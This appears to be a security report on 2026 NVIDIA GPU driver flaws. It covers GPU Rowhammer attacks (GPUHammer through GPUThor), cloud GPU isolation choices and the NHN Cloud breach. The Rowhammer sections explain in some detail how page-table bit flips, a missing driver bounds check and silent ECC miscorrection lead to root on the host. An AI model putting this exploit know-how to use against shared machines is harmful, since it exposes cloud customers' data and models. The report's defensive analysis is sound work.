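NVIDIA knew of no attacks using the January flaws when it published them. In September, someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse released demonstration code for GreenSection, an NVIDIA memory-corruption flaw. In *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day*, Paganini (2026) calls it a zero-day, a flaw that becomes public or that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Such releases leave operators very little time to protect a shared machine.

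### Why the counts rose

The September bulletin listed about seven times as many flaws as the May bulletin. NVIDIA's developers are unlikely to have added that many bugs in four months. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the update also covers the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPU generations, the oldest of which dates from 2014. Some of the flaws may therefore have been in the driver for years before anyone found them.

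More people are looking for flaws. NVIDIA's acknowledgements for the past two years include universities, cloud companies, the NATO Cyber Security Centre and an automated discovery system from Tencent. NVIDIA's own staff may have found many of the September flaws. ThreatRoundup names five of the more serious ones, and the acknowledgements credit none of them to an outside researcher. This is weak evidence, because NVIDIA may add names late and some researchers prefer to stay anonymous.

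stack.watch counted 418 flaws across all NVIDIA products in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 174 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024. The 2026 figure is 2.4 times the previous year's, while one of Cornelißen's counts for all software roughly doubled over the same period. NVIDIA's increase is therefore not much faster than the increase for software in general. More searching, including the growing use of AI to find bugs, probably explains part of both increases.

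However, NVIDIA's CVE total is a poor measure of flaws in its driver. Many of the latest entries are for AI software such as Megatron-LM, which trains language models, and for Slurm, which schedules jobs on clusters. A company that publishes more software will usually have more CVEs, even if its driver has not changed.

The number of flaws reported also depends on how NVIDIA groups them. If LevelBlue is right, CVE-2026-24190 covers the same mistake in 14 handlers, and NVIDIA could have given each one its own identifier. For the same bulletin, TechRadar counted 14 flaws in May, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) listed 15.

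Severity ratings vary even more. Cybersecurity Help rated all of the May flaws low, although NVIDIA rated most of them high. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026) compares some of NVIDIA's scores with assessments by NIST's own analysts, and the two agreed on 248 of 320 individual ratings, or 77.5 percent. The September bulletin's 63 high ratings are therefore NVIDIA's judgement, and another analyst might have given a different number.

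More searching for flaws is the most likely main cause of the rise, although the public figures can't cleanly separate its effect from changes in reporting. Operators face much the same risk either way, because the flaws existed before NVIDIA counted them and remain on machines with old drivers.

The risk also depends on who uses the machine. In *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), OSG, a US research-computing consortium, judged the Linux driver flaws more relevant to its members than the Triton and TensorRT-LLM flaws that NVIDIA had also fixed. This makes sense because many people can run code on the same machines in a research cluster.

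### Automated testing

Fuzzing finds bugs by sending a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. GPU drivers are difficult to fuzz because they often accept a request only after several others. For example, the driver rejects a request for memory if the fuzzer has not opened the right files first. Timing also matters, and fuzzers have traditionally needed a physical GPU for each machine they test.

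Jung and colleagues avoided needing so many GPUs by recording a driver while an ordinary program used a real GPU. They saved the driver's state, moved it to a virtual machine without a GPU, and replayed the GPU's recorded responses. The fuzzer could then start from a realistic point, with the right files already open, and run on many ordinary machines at once.

*Moneta* found five bugs in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's Radeon driver and two in Arm's Mali driver. Five of the ten received CVE identifiers. The dbugs page *Yongwan Jo* credits one of the project's researchers with finding CVE-2024-0090, an out-of-bounds write in NVIDIA's driver with a severity score of 7.8.

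Fuzzers that look for crashes are better at finding memory errors than missing permissions. If a driver wrongly lets one user read another's memory, it may return the data without crashing or reporting an error. To catch this, a tester has to know which requests the driver should have refused. Flaw counts based on fuzzing may therefore leave out many flaws like CVE-2026-24190.

GraphicsFuzz found some of these quieter flaws by testing how drivers handle shaders, the small programs that draw graphics. It altered shaders in ways that should not have changed the picture, then looked for differences as well as crashes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a retrospective on the project, reports that it found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver it tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs. Another, which NVIDIA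 fixed in its Linux driver, could freeze the machine (CVE-2017-6259).

Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and used its methods to add hundreds of tests to the suite that drivers must pass to meet the Vulkan graphics standard. Android's compatibility tests include the same suite, so phone makers must check for many known bugs before they release a driver, though a driver that passes may still have others.

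### Phones and other accelerators

Phones use different GPU drivers, mainly for Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, but they have a similar problem. Almost any app needs the GPU to draw its screen, so a malicious app can reach the kernel driver without special permissions, just as a container on a GPU cluster can. Arm in 2023 and Qualcomm in 2025 reported signs of limited, targeted attacks on flaws in their GPU drivers, including CVE-2023-4211 in Mali and CVE-2025-21479 in Adreno.

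*Page Use-After-Free* (Kim, 2024) uses a Mali flaw to explain an especially dangerous kind of memory error. Memory is divided into pages, and a driver may free a page while a page table still gives a program access to it. Once the kernel reuses the page, the program can read or change its new contents. Existing defences often fail to stop this because the program's mapping looks valid. The same mistake is possible in any driver that manages page tables, including drivers used in data centres.

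Flaws in a phone's user-level GPU libraries are usually less serious than flaws in the kernel driver, since those libraries have only the app's permissions. *Keep Me Updated* (2024), a study of closed-source code in Android phones, found 19 vulnerabilities in Mali's libraries in preliminary experiments. The researchers ran the libraries' shader compiler on ordinary processors, without the phones' GPUs. Their method skipped some of the compiler's last stages, and they consider their results a conservative estimate.

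Control of a phone's kernel usually exposes one person's data, while control of the kernel on a shared cluster machine may expose the models and credentials of every customer. The NHN Cloud breach shows that NVIDIA's driver is becoming a target for real attacks as well as research, and the history of attacks on phone drivers suggests there will be more.

There is much less public evidence about other data-centre accelerators. *Moneta* found three bugs in AMD's Radeon driver and five in NVIDIA's, but this small difference does not show that AMD's driver is safer, since the fuzzer may not have tested both equally thoroughly. Chips such as Google's TPUs, which customers mostly rent instead of buying, are harder for outsiders to study, so a short list of known flaws may only mean that few people have been able to look.

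## From flipped bits in GPU memory to root on the host

Even a bug-free driver relies on the GPU's memory to keep the values it writes there. Since 2025, researchers have shown that an ordinary user's program can change some of those values without permission to write to them. In 2026, they used such changes to become root on the host machine.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and reading any part of a row activates all of it. If a program rapidly activates one row thousands of times, cells in nearby rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. The program needs permission only to read its own rows. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014.

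In *RowHammer*, a retrospective on the discovery, Mutlu and Kim note that the flips occur in predictable places. An attacker can therefore search the memory for a weak cell, arrange for valuable data to occupy it, and then flip the same bit again.

GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, restores the charge in every row at least once every 32 milliseconds, so the attacker has to flip the bit before the next refresh. Hu, Brown and colleagues found in *GDDRHammer* that a flip typically takes about 11,000 activations. The chips also have a defence called Target Row Refresh, which looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, so attackers get past it by activating many decoy rows as well.

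### The first flips on a graphics card

Rowhammer affected ordinary computers long before anyone made it work on a separate graphics card. The card is harder to attack because NVIDIA does not publish which addresses share a row. GPU memory also responds more slowly than main memory and refreshes more often, so an attacker has time for fewer activations between refreshes.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) at the University of Toronto overcame these obstacles in *GPUHammer*. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that some cloud providers also rent out, they produced eight bit flips across four banks (independent blocks of memory).

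These few flips were enough to ruin an AI model. Some of the bits that store a weight set its scale, so flipping just one of them can turn a small weight into an enormous one. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent in one case. The attacker only had to share a GPU with the victim, but could not read the victim's data or gain further permissions.

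In July 2025, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair flipped bits. At the time, ECC stopped the attack.

### Page tables as a target

An attacker can do much more by flipping a bit in a page table, which NVIDIA's driver keeps in the GPU's own memory. Each entry gives the location of one page of memory and specifies whether the page is on the card or in the host's main memory.

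If a bit flips in a page's location stored in one of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program reaches a different page from the one the driver intended. That page is usually of little use, but it might contain another of the attacker's page tables. If it does, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and gain access to any memory on the card.

They can also edit an entry so that it points to the host's memory. The GPU can then read and write all of the host's memory unless the IOMMU is on, which limits the GPU to memory that the driver has shared with it. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings, so many machines probably run without this protection.

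Two teams independently published attacks of this kind in April 2026, and both attacks needed the IOMMU to be off. For *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of their target, in several banks at once. They found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards, which is strong evidence that the Toronto team had not just tested an unusually weak card. They found none on eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada.

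In the experiment, the attacking program read and overwrote a secret belonging to another process on the CPU, and could do the same anywhere else in the host's memory. This took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for a suitable flip. The victim process printed the secret's address, which a real attacker would have had to find. The experiment did not open a root shell, though accounts of this work often describe a complete takeover of the host. Someone who can write to all of the host's memory does have everything they need to become root.

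The other attack, GeForge, did open a root shell on an RTX 3060 consumer card. According to the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits*, GeForge differs mainly in corrupting the page directory, the level just above the last page table. Schneier reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the 3060 and 202 on the workstation card, and that its researchers believed the attack would work on both.

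### How GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU

A day later, the Toronto team announced *GPUBreach*, which reaches root even when the IOMMU is on. Like the other two attacks, it begins with a corrupted page-table entry.

The driver stores page tables in 2 MB regions, and the first region is well away from users' data. Once that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the same memory pool that users draw on. Lin and colleagues filled the first region, then freed the page with the weak cell just as the driver needed space for a new table.

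They detected that moment by measuring delays. The GPU's memory was already full, so the driver had to move some data to the host before it could create a table, which noticeably slowed the request. The researchers had found 34 flips in six banks, and nine of those flips were in a useful part of a page-table entry. Finding each useful flip took about three hours, but the attack then took 17 seconds on average.

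The attacker now controls all of the GPU's memory, but the IOMMU still protects most of the host's memory. The next stage uses the buffers through which the GPU and its driver communicate. One of these holds messages from the GPU System Processor, and normally only that processor's trusted firmware writes to it. An attacker who controls the page tables can also write to it, and the IOMMU allows this because the GPU has permission to use the buffer.

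Each message includes a count of its pieces. The driver copies those pieces into a kernel buffer with room for 16, but does not check that the count is 16 or less. The researchers supplied a larger count, which made the driver write past the end of the buffer and over some of its own pointers. This let them write four bytes at a time anywhere in the kernel's memory, which they used to change the owner of their process to root. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, but the kernel kept running normally.

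The last stage is an ordinary out-of-bounds write that the driver's developers could have prevented with one comparison. They presumably saw little need for this check because the messages came from NVIDIA's own firmware. The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver uses data from the card without checking it. In some of these, the debugging version of the driver has a check, but the version customers receive does not.

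The attack works only if the attacker knows where the kernel keeps certain data, and the researchers assumed that a separate leak would reveal this. The assumption is reasonable because such leaks are common, but an operator who prevents them would make the attack harder.

If the driver runs in a cloud virtual machine (VM), the attacker gets root only in that VM and still has to get past the hypervisor.

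### What an attacker can do with the GPU's memory

The first stage of *GPUBreach* alone lets an attacker steal or alter other users' data on the card. To test this, Lin and colleagues attacked cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A private key stays in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds during a key exchange, but reading the whole memory takes more than ten seconds.

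The researchers therefore narrowed the search to about 100 pages likely to hold the key, and read from these as soon as they saw the victim's program request memory. They recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges. At that rate, an attacker could expect to obtain many keys from a busy server, but could not reliably intercept one particular exchange. A model's weights are an easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the server runs.

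In another test, the researchers changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories in the full ImageNet test. The models' speed changed by less than 7 percent.

The paper describes this sabotage as stealthier than changing weights, because an operator who checks the weights would find them intact. But anyone who looked at the model's answers would notice an accuracy of 0.1 percent. A change that spoiled only a few answers would be much more dangerous, but the researchers did not look for one and instead chose the instruction that did the most damage.

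### Would larger pages stop the attack?

*GPUBreach* works only if the attacker can fill a 2 MB region with page-table entries, so one proposed defence is to make filling the region require more memory than the card has. The amount required depends on the size of the pages that the entries describe.

| Page size | Size of one entry | Entries in a 2 MB region | Memory those entries map |
|---|---|---|---|
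| 2 MB | 16 bytes | 131,072 | 256 GB |
| 64 KB | 8 bytes | 262,144 | 16 GB |
| 4 KB | 8 bytes | 262,144 | 1 GB |

With 2 MB pages, an attacker would need 256 GB to fill one region, more than the 48 GB on the A6000 or the 180 GB on NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU. With 4 KB pages, the attacker needs 1 GB. The driver normally combines small pages into larger ones, but the researchers found request patterns that prevented this.

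If NVIDIA restricted small pages, the attack would become impractical on most cards. Blocking only the 4 KB size would do little to protect an A6000, which can easily fit the 16 GB the attack would need. Blocking both small sizes would force the GPU and CPU to exchange data through shared memory in 2 MB pieces, even when they needed only a few kilobytes. The researchers estimate that access to this memory could take up to 256 times as long.

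The calculation also assumes that every entry maps a different page. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu and colleagues mapped many addresses to the same 2 MB page to fill page tables without using much memory. *GPUBreach* reports a similar attempt, but the program crashed after creating four regions. Restricting small pages would therefore stop *GPUBreach* as published, but probably not *GDDRHammer*.

### Why error correction can fail

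None of these attacks worked with ECC on. ECC was still a fragile defence, because NVIDIA's version can correct one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two, but may fail if there are three.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a memory stores each bit as four copies, so that the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111.

- If one bit of 0000 flips, the memory finds 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory can restore the original.
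- If two bits flip, it finds 0011. Both valid patterns are equally close, so the memory can only report an error.
- If three bits flip, it finds 0111. This looks like 1111 with a single error, so the memory flips the last bit and reports a successful correction.

Real codes use much less check data than this. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor* that NVIDIA's cards store one byte of it for every 16 bytes. But the principle is the same, and three flips can look like one flip in a different valid pattern.

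Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already exploited this weakness in ordinary memory in *ECC.fail*, which demonstrated Rowhammer on servers whose DDR4 memory had ECC. GPUs seemed safer only because researchers had found so few bit flips in their memory that two or three were very unlikely to occur in the same 16 bytes.

*GPUThor*, also from the University of Toronto, removed that protection by producing far more flips. Earlier attacks on GPUs activated the important row only about as often as each decoy, because the GPU merged the repeated requests when a program tried to activate it more often. The researchers found a way to distribute the requests across the GPU so that it carried out each one separately. They also found that Target Row Refresh probably acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps. Together, these findings let them activate the important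 row 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* had.

They tested four Ampere workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each card for a day per bank.

| Card | Flips per GB | Pairs of flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | About 72,000 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | About 75,000 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | About 377,000 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | About 114,000 | 53 | 0 |

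*GPUThor*'s headline claim is up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as *GPUHammer*, but this compares its result on an A5000 with *GPUHammer*'s published result on an A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same cards, *GPUThor* produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips. With ECC off, it cut the time to become root on the A6000 from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

### Whether GPUThor reached root with error correction on

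Press accounts of this result conflict. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack reached root on all four cards with ECC on. Enoch Root (2026), in Kaspersky's *GPUThor*, writes that the researchers could not demonstrate code execution at all.

According to the paper, the researchers became root with ECC on, but only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. CyberInsider describes the result correctly.

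With ECC on, the researchers hammered four banks of the A6000 for about a day each. They recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, roughly one an hour, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to the wrong value. In August, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent error from a day of hammering a single bank.

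The silent error gave the researchers the more powerful attack. Because the card treated it as a successful repair and kept running, they could follow the same route as *GPUBreach* and become root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

The card stops every program when it detects an error, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted page-table entry. The researchers predicted where the entry would point and put another page table there in advance. They then needed less than a millisecond to change their process's owner to root. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this attack. It worked only with the IOMMU off, because the longer *GPUBreach* route cannot finish before the card stops the program.

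In both cases, the attacker first has to find a suitable group of weak cells. The card retires a row after a detected error, so the researchers located the cells one at a time to avoid triggering an error too early. The search took about four days, and the final attack less than two minutes.

There is therefore strong evidence that ECC can fail, but only weak evidence of how often. With the IOMMU on, the attack depends on silent errors, and the researchers found only one across four banks. An A6000 has 384 banks, so it would have around 100 such errors if the rest were similar, but an estimate based on a single error could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

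An attacker who only wants to disrupt jobs has a much easier task. Each detected error stops every job on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers estimate that repeated attacks could make a cloud machine unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, their A6000 had marked itself as eligible for replacement.

The table compares the conditions under which each attack achieved its main result. The flip counts come from different A6000 cards, so small differences in the counts mean little.

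| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Main result | IOMMU | ECC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined another user's model | Not relevant | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Read and wrote all host memory | Off | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root, on an RTX 3060 | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root | On | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root | On, using the silent error | On |

### Which cards are vulnerable

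All the published flips on NVIDIA cards are on Ampere models with GDDR6 memory. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues found no flips on the A10 (another Ampere card), several Ada cards, or the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This does not prove that those cards are safe, because the researchers tested only 1 GB on each and a different pattern of activations might work.

The lack of flips on HBM matters because NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs for AI, such as the A100 and H100, use it. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say that neither GPU is currently vulnerable, and suggest that error correction inside the memory chips hides single flips. Hu and colleagues cite research that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune.

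The Next Web suggests that *GPUThor* might work on the A100. The paper claims only that the A100's error correction would also fail against some triple bit flips if they occurred, and nobody has shown that an attacker can cause them there.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect as unknown when an operator partitions the GPU in hardware or runs it in confidential-computing mode. They tested the final stage, in which the driver's missing check gives root, with simulated flips on an RTX 3080 laptop and an L4 server card, and it worked on both. Anyone who finds real flips on these cards would therefore already have a way to become root.

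### NVIDIA's advice and the proposed fixes

After the *GPUHammer* research, NVIDIA told owners to turn on ECC, and its advice stayed much the same for more than a year. It repeated the advice when Hu and colleagues reported *GDDRHammer*. When the Toronto team reported *GPUBreach* in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice.

Many operators did not follow the advice to enable ECC, which uses 6.25 percent of a GDDR6 card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers left ECC off by default.

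NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026, just before *GPUThor* was published. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA now recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring the card for memory errors, and restricting untrusted programs. Using ECC and the IOMMU together is much better than using either alone, because the attacker must then rely on rare silent errors. Operators of vulnerable cards have good reason to act quickly, because the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November.

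Monitoring is most likely to help during the days when an attacker is searching for weak cells, because the card counts every flip it corrects. A sudden rise in this count is a strong warning sign, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A silent error does not cause the card to retire a row, so an administrator who waits for retired rows could miss the most serious attack.

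A driver update would be the easiest fix for NVIDIA to distribute. *GPUBreach* recommends that the driver copy all data from the card into a separate buffer and check it before use. This would not protect other users' data on the GPU, but it would block the known route to root when the IOMMU is on. *GPUThor* reused that route in 2026, so the driver on its test machine still lacked the check. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since added it.

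The driver could also keep page tables physically separate from users' data. Hu and colleagues warn that this is hard because the order of addresses does not match the order of rows in the chip. They found flips in rows up to 15 positions away from the ones they hammered, so a small gap between addresses would not be enough. Another proposal is to store a cryptographic code with each page table, which would let the GPU detect any number of flips before using a corrupted entry.

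Preventing the bit flips will probably require new memory hardware. The most promising designs count how often a program activates each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bit can flip. Stronger error correction would also help, but would use more memory and slow the card further. Owners can't add either to an existing card. *GPUThor* recommends that they not share a card between customers who don't trust each other, but this doesn't protect a customer who has a card to themselves and runs somebody else's code on it.

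## Virtual machines and shared GPUs

A cloud provider that rents GPUs to strangers usually gives each customer a virtual machine, because customers in containers on the same host would share one kernel. Depending on how the provider connects the GPU to the virtual machines, a flaw in the GPU driver can expose either only the customer whose machine runs the driver or everyone on the host.

### What a virtual machine adds to a container

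Programs in a container send requests, known as system calls, directly to the host's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in any of them might let an attacker escape the container. A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel to handle its programs' system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel becomes root in the guest but still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

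The processor helps enforce this boundary. It runs most of the guest's instructions directly but checks the guest's memory accesses against a second set of page tables that only the hypervisor can change. To get anything from outside, such as data from its virtual disk, the guest has to send a request to the hypervisor or another program on the host.

Most of these requests are for virtual disks and network cards. The interface is much smaller than a full kernel's, so developers can check it more thoroughly, though they still miss flaws such as October's PwnEscape.

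The interface between a guest virtual machine and its host is harder to keep small for a GPU than for a network card. A virtual network card mainly sends and receives packets, while a GPU driver handles memory, programs and scheduling through hundreds of types of request. A provider can keep those requests away from the host by giving a guest direct access to a physical GPU, but sharing one GPU among several guests requires extra software on the host.

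### A whole GPU for one guest

In GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a physical card to one guest, and the host stops using it. The guest runs NVIDIA's ordinary kernel driver, which controls the card directly. The IOMMU lets the card read and write only that guest's memory.

A flaw in the kernel driver then gives an attacker root only in that guest. Customers who rent a whole guest normally have root there already, so they would gain little from the flaw. It is still dangerous if the customer runs other people's code, for example in containers for several teams.

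Someone with root in the guest can send the card commands that the normal driver would never send. The provider therefore relies on the card to reject firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, and has to clear the card's memory before the next customer uses it. On servers whose GPUs are connected by fast direct links, the provider also has to separate different customers' links.

Passthrough is almost as fast as running without a virtual machine. Its main disadvantage is cost, since a customer who needs a tenth of a GPU has to rent all of it.

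### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides a card in hardware. An A100 can have up to seven instances, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache. One customer's heavy job should therefore not slow down other customers' jobs, and a crash in one instance normally leaves the rest running. The instances come in fixed sizes, so part of the card may go unused.

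MIG instances on the same machine share one kernel driver. If seven containers each have their own instance, a flaw in that driver can give an attacker root on the machine and access to all seven containers. An administrator who thinks of the instances as separate GPUs could easily miss this risk.

A provider can also give the instances to separate guests, each with its own kernel and driver. This requires NVIDIA's vGPU software on the host, which also divides cards that have no hardware partitions.

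### vGPUs and the software that manages them

In a time-shared vGPU, each guest has a fixed amount of the card's memory, and the guests take turns using its processing units. Each guest runs its own driver. On the host, a privileged program called the vGPU manager sets up the shares and handles requests that the guests can't safely carry out themselves. A request takes this route:

1. A program asks its guest's driver for something that affects how the card is set up, such as a new queue for its work.
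2. The guest's driver passes a message to the vGPU manager. Untrusted values leave the guest at this point.
3. The manager has to check the values in the message, and whether the resources it mentions belong to that guest.
4. The manager carries out the request with the host's permissions and returns the result.
5. The program sends its calculations directly to the card, because passing each one through the host would be too slow.

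The manager cannot rely on any check in the guest's driver, because an attacker with root in the guest can replace that driver. The manager can have the same kinds of bugs as the kernel driver, such as a missing length check, but the consequences are worse because an out-of-bounds write in the manager could let a guest run code on the host. The manager can also become a confused deputy if it accepts a reference to another guest's memory and opens that memory with its own permissions.

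An attacker with an ordinary account in a guest would probably need two flaws, one to become root there and another in the manager. A customer who rented the guest would need only the flaw in the manager.

Lin and colleagues left vGPUs and MIG out of their Rowhammer experiments because operators mainly use them on server GPUs with HBM. But the vulnerable A6000 also supports vGPUs, so a provider that divides one among customers can't assume that the partitions would prevent Rowhammer attacks between them.

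### Sharing a GPU between containers

Containers can also share a GPU through a single kernel driver, without vGPU software. This is the cheapest way to fill a GPU with small jobs, and it suits a team whose members trust one another.

Sharing a GPU between containers is the weakest arrangement for customers who don't trust each other, because one driver flaw can expose every container on the machine. Even without a flaw, one job can leave too little GPU memory for the others, because simple time-sharing does not limit how much each container takes. If all the containers run inside one customer's virtual machine, the hypervisor should stop the damage from spreading to other customers.

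### Sandboxed containers

gVisor and Kata Containers, both open source, use different methods to isolate jobs more strongly than ordinary containers do, without making operators manage a full virtual machine for every job.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the machine. This kernel runs as an ordinary program with few permissions and handles most system calls itself. It cannot do this for GPU requests, because only NVIDIA's driver can operate the card. A component called nvproxy therefore checks each GPU request against a list of those that supported programs need, passes on the ones it recognises and rejects the rest.

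This filtering keeps attackers from reaching flaws in how the driver handles rarely used requests. It can't block requests that every CUDA program needs, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the real driver's handling of those and gain root on the machine. Quarkslab's two flaws, for example, were in the handling of memory requests, which gVisor can't simply forbid. The filter also doesn't inspect the calculations a program sends to the card, so it would not recognise a Rowhammer attack.

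gVisor adds a delay to each system call. This can noticeably slow a program that opens many small files, but it has little effect on a long GPU calculation. The filter must also support the exact driver version, because NVIDIA changes the format of its requests. An operator may therefore have to wait for a new version of gVisor before installing a driver update, even an urgent security fix.

Kata Containers runs each container, or small group of containers, in its own lightweight virtual machine. With passthrough, the GPU driver runs in that machine's kernel. An attacker can send the driver any request, but a successful attack gives them root only in the virtual machine that runs their own job. They need a flaw in the hypervisor, the GPU or the IOMMU to go further.

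Kata has more overhead than gVisor because each job has to start a kernel and reserve memory for it. Jobs also can't share a GPU unless the operator adds vGPU software. For strangers' code that needs a whole GPU anyway, Kata is probably the better choice because it doesn't depend on a correct list of which requests to the host's driver are safe.

Neither sandbox protects the software that runs on the host to set up containers. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is such software, and its 2024 flaw exposed the host's files even to containers running under gVisor.

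| Arrangement | Where the kernel driver runs | What a flaw in that driver exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | In the guest | That guest | A whole GPU for each guest |
| vGPU, with or without MIG | In each guest, with the vGPU manager and a driver on the host | One guest if the flaw is in the guest's driver, possibly all guests if it is on the host | Extra host software and licences |
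| Containers, with or without MIG | In the kernel they share | Every container on that machine | Weak isolation |
| gVisor | In the machine's kernel, behind a filter | Every container on that machine, if the filter permits the request | Slower system calls, delayed driver updates |
| Kata with passthrough | In a small guest for each job or group | That small guest | Memory, start-up time and a whole GPU |

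### The vGPU flaws of September 2026

Security NEXT reports that at least one of the 16 vGPU flaws in NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September was Critical, a rating that none of the driver flaws received. CVE-2026-47574, the only identifier Security NEXT gives, is probably the Critical one.

Under CVSS version 3.1, a local flaw that requires an ordinary account cannot reach the 9.0 needed for a Critical rating, even if its scope changes. NVIDIA must therefore have decided that an attacker could exploit the Critical flaw from another machine or without privileges. With the same ratings as the OpenShift AI flaw, it would score 9.9. An analyst might reasonably choose such ratings for an attack from a guest, since the guest is in some ways a separate machine and its user has no account on the host.

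Customers can update the driver in their own guest, but only the provider can update the vGPU manager. The provider may first have to stop every guest on the host or move it to another host, which is a strong incentive to delay the update. A host that uses only passthrough doesn't run the manager, so flaws in the manager don't affect it.

### The NHN Cloud breach

Two months after the bulletin, attackers used NVIDIA's driver to reach the hypervisors of NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, and runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the centre has operated since October 2023, serves about 200 institutions and companies, and received NVIDIA B300 GPUs in August.

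In a notice published on 6 December, NHN Cloud confirmed that an outside attacker had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to enter containers in Gwangju, and that malware had infected the hypervisor layer. The company's records also showed that some customers' virtual servers on the affected hypervisors had communicated with outside addresses.

The wider damage became clear over the next three days. In *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*, published in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, 차 (2026) reports NHN Cloud's finding that the intrusion spread from Gwangju to the company's data centre in Pangyo. There it led to a leak from NHN Payco, the payment company in the same group.

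| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 a.m. | First recorded attempt to break in |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud discovers the unauthorised access and malware |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice and reports no confirmed leak of personal data |
| 7 December, 9 a.m. | NHN Cloud restores access to its programming interfaces in all regions |
| 8 December | NHN Payco confirms a leak affecting about 5.7 million individual members and 360,000 merchants |

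The leaked data included names, mobile phone numbers, account numbers and, for some members, national identity numbers. The headline of 이 (2026), *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)*, quotes an assurance that the leak did not include payment information, but that assurance evidently doesn't cover account numbers.

김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*, contrasts the leak with NHN Cloud's earlier statement that it had not confirmed one. The statement may have been accurate at the time, but the company made it a day after discovering the breach, when the investigation had barely begun, so it was poor evidence that customers' data was safe.

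Reports disagree on some details of the notice. ThreatRoundup describes one compromised hypervisor, while 차 and Faisal describe several. Faisal says the content of services on the affected customer servers had been exposed, whereas 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) describes it as at risk of exposure. The difference matters to customers deciding whether to treat every password on a server as stolen, but assuming they were stolen would be safer.

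NHN Cloud blocked two of the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used and revoked credentials that might have leaked. It also shut down the programming interface of a compromised management tool. The company reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and asked customers to search their logs for traffic to the two addresses.

### What is still unknown

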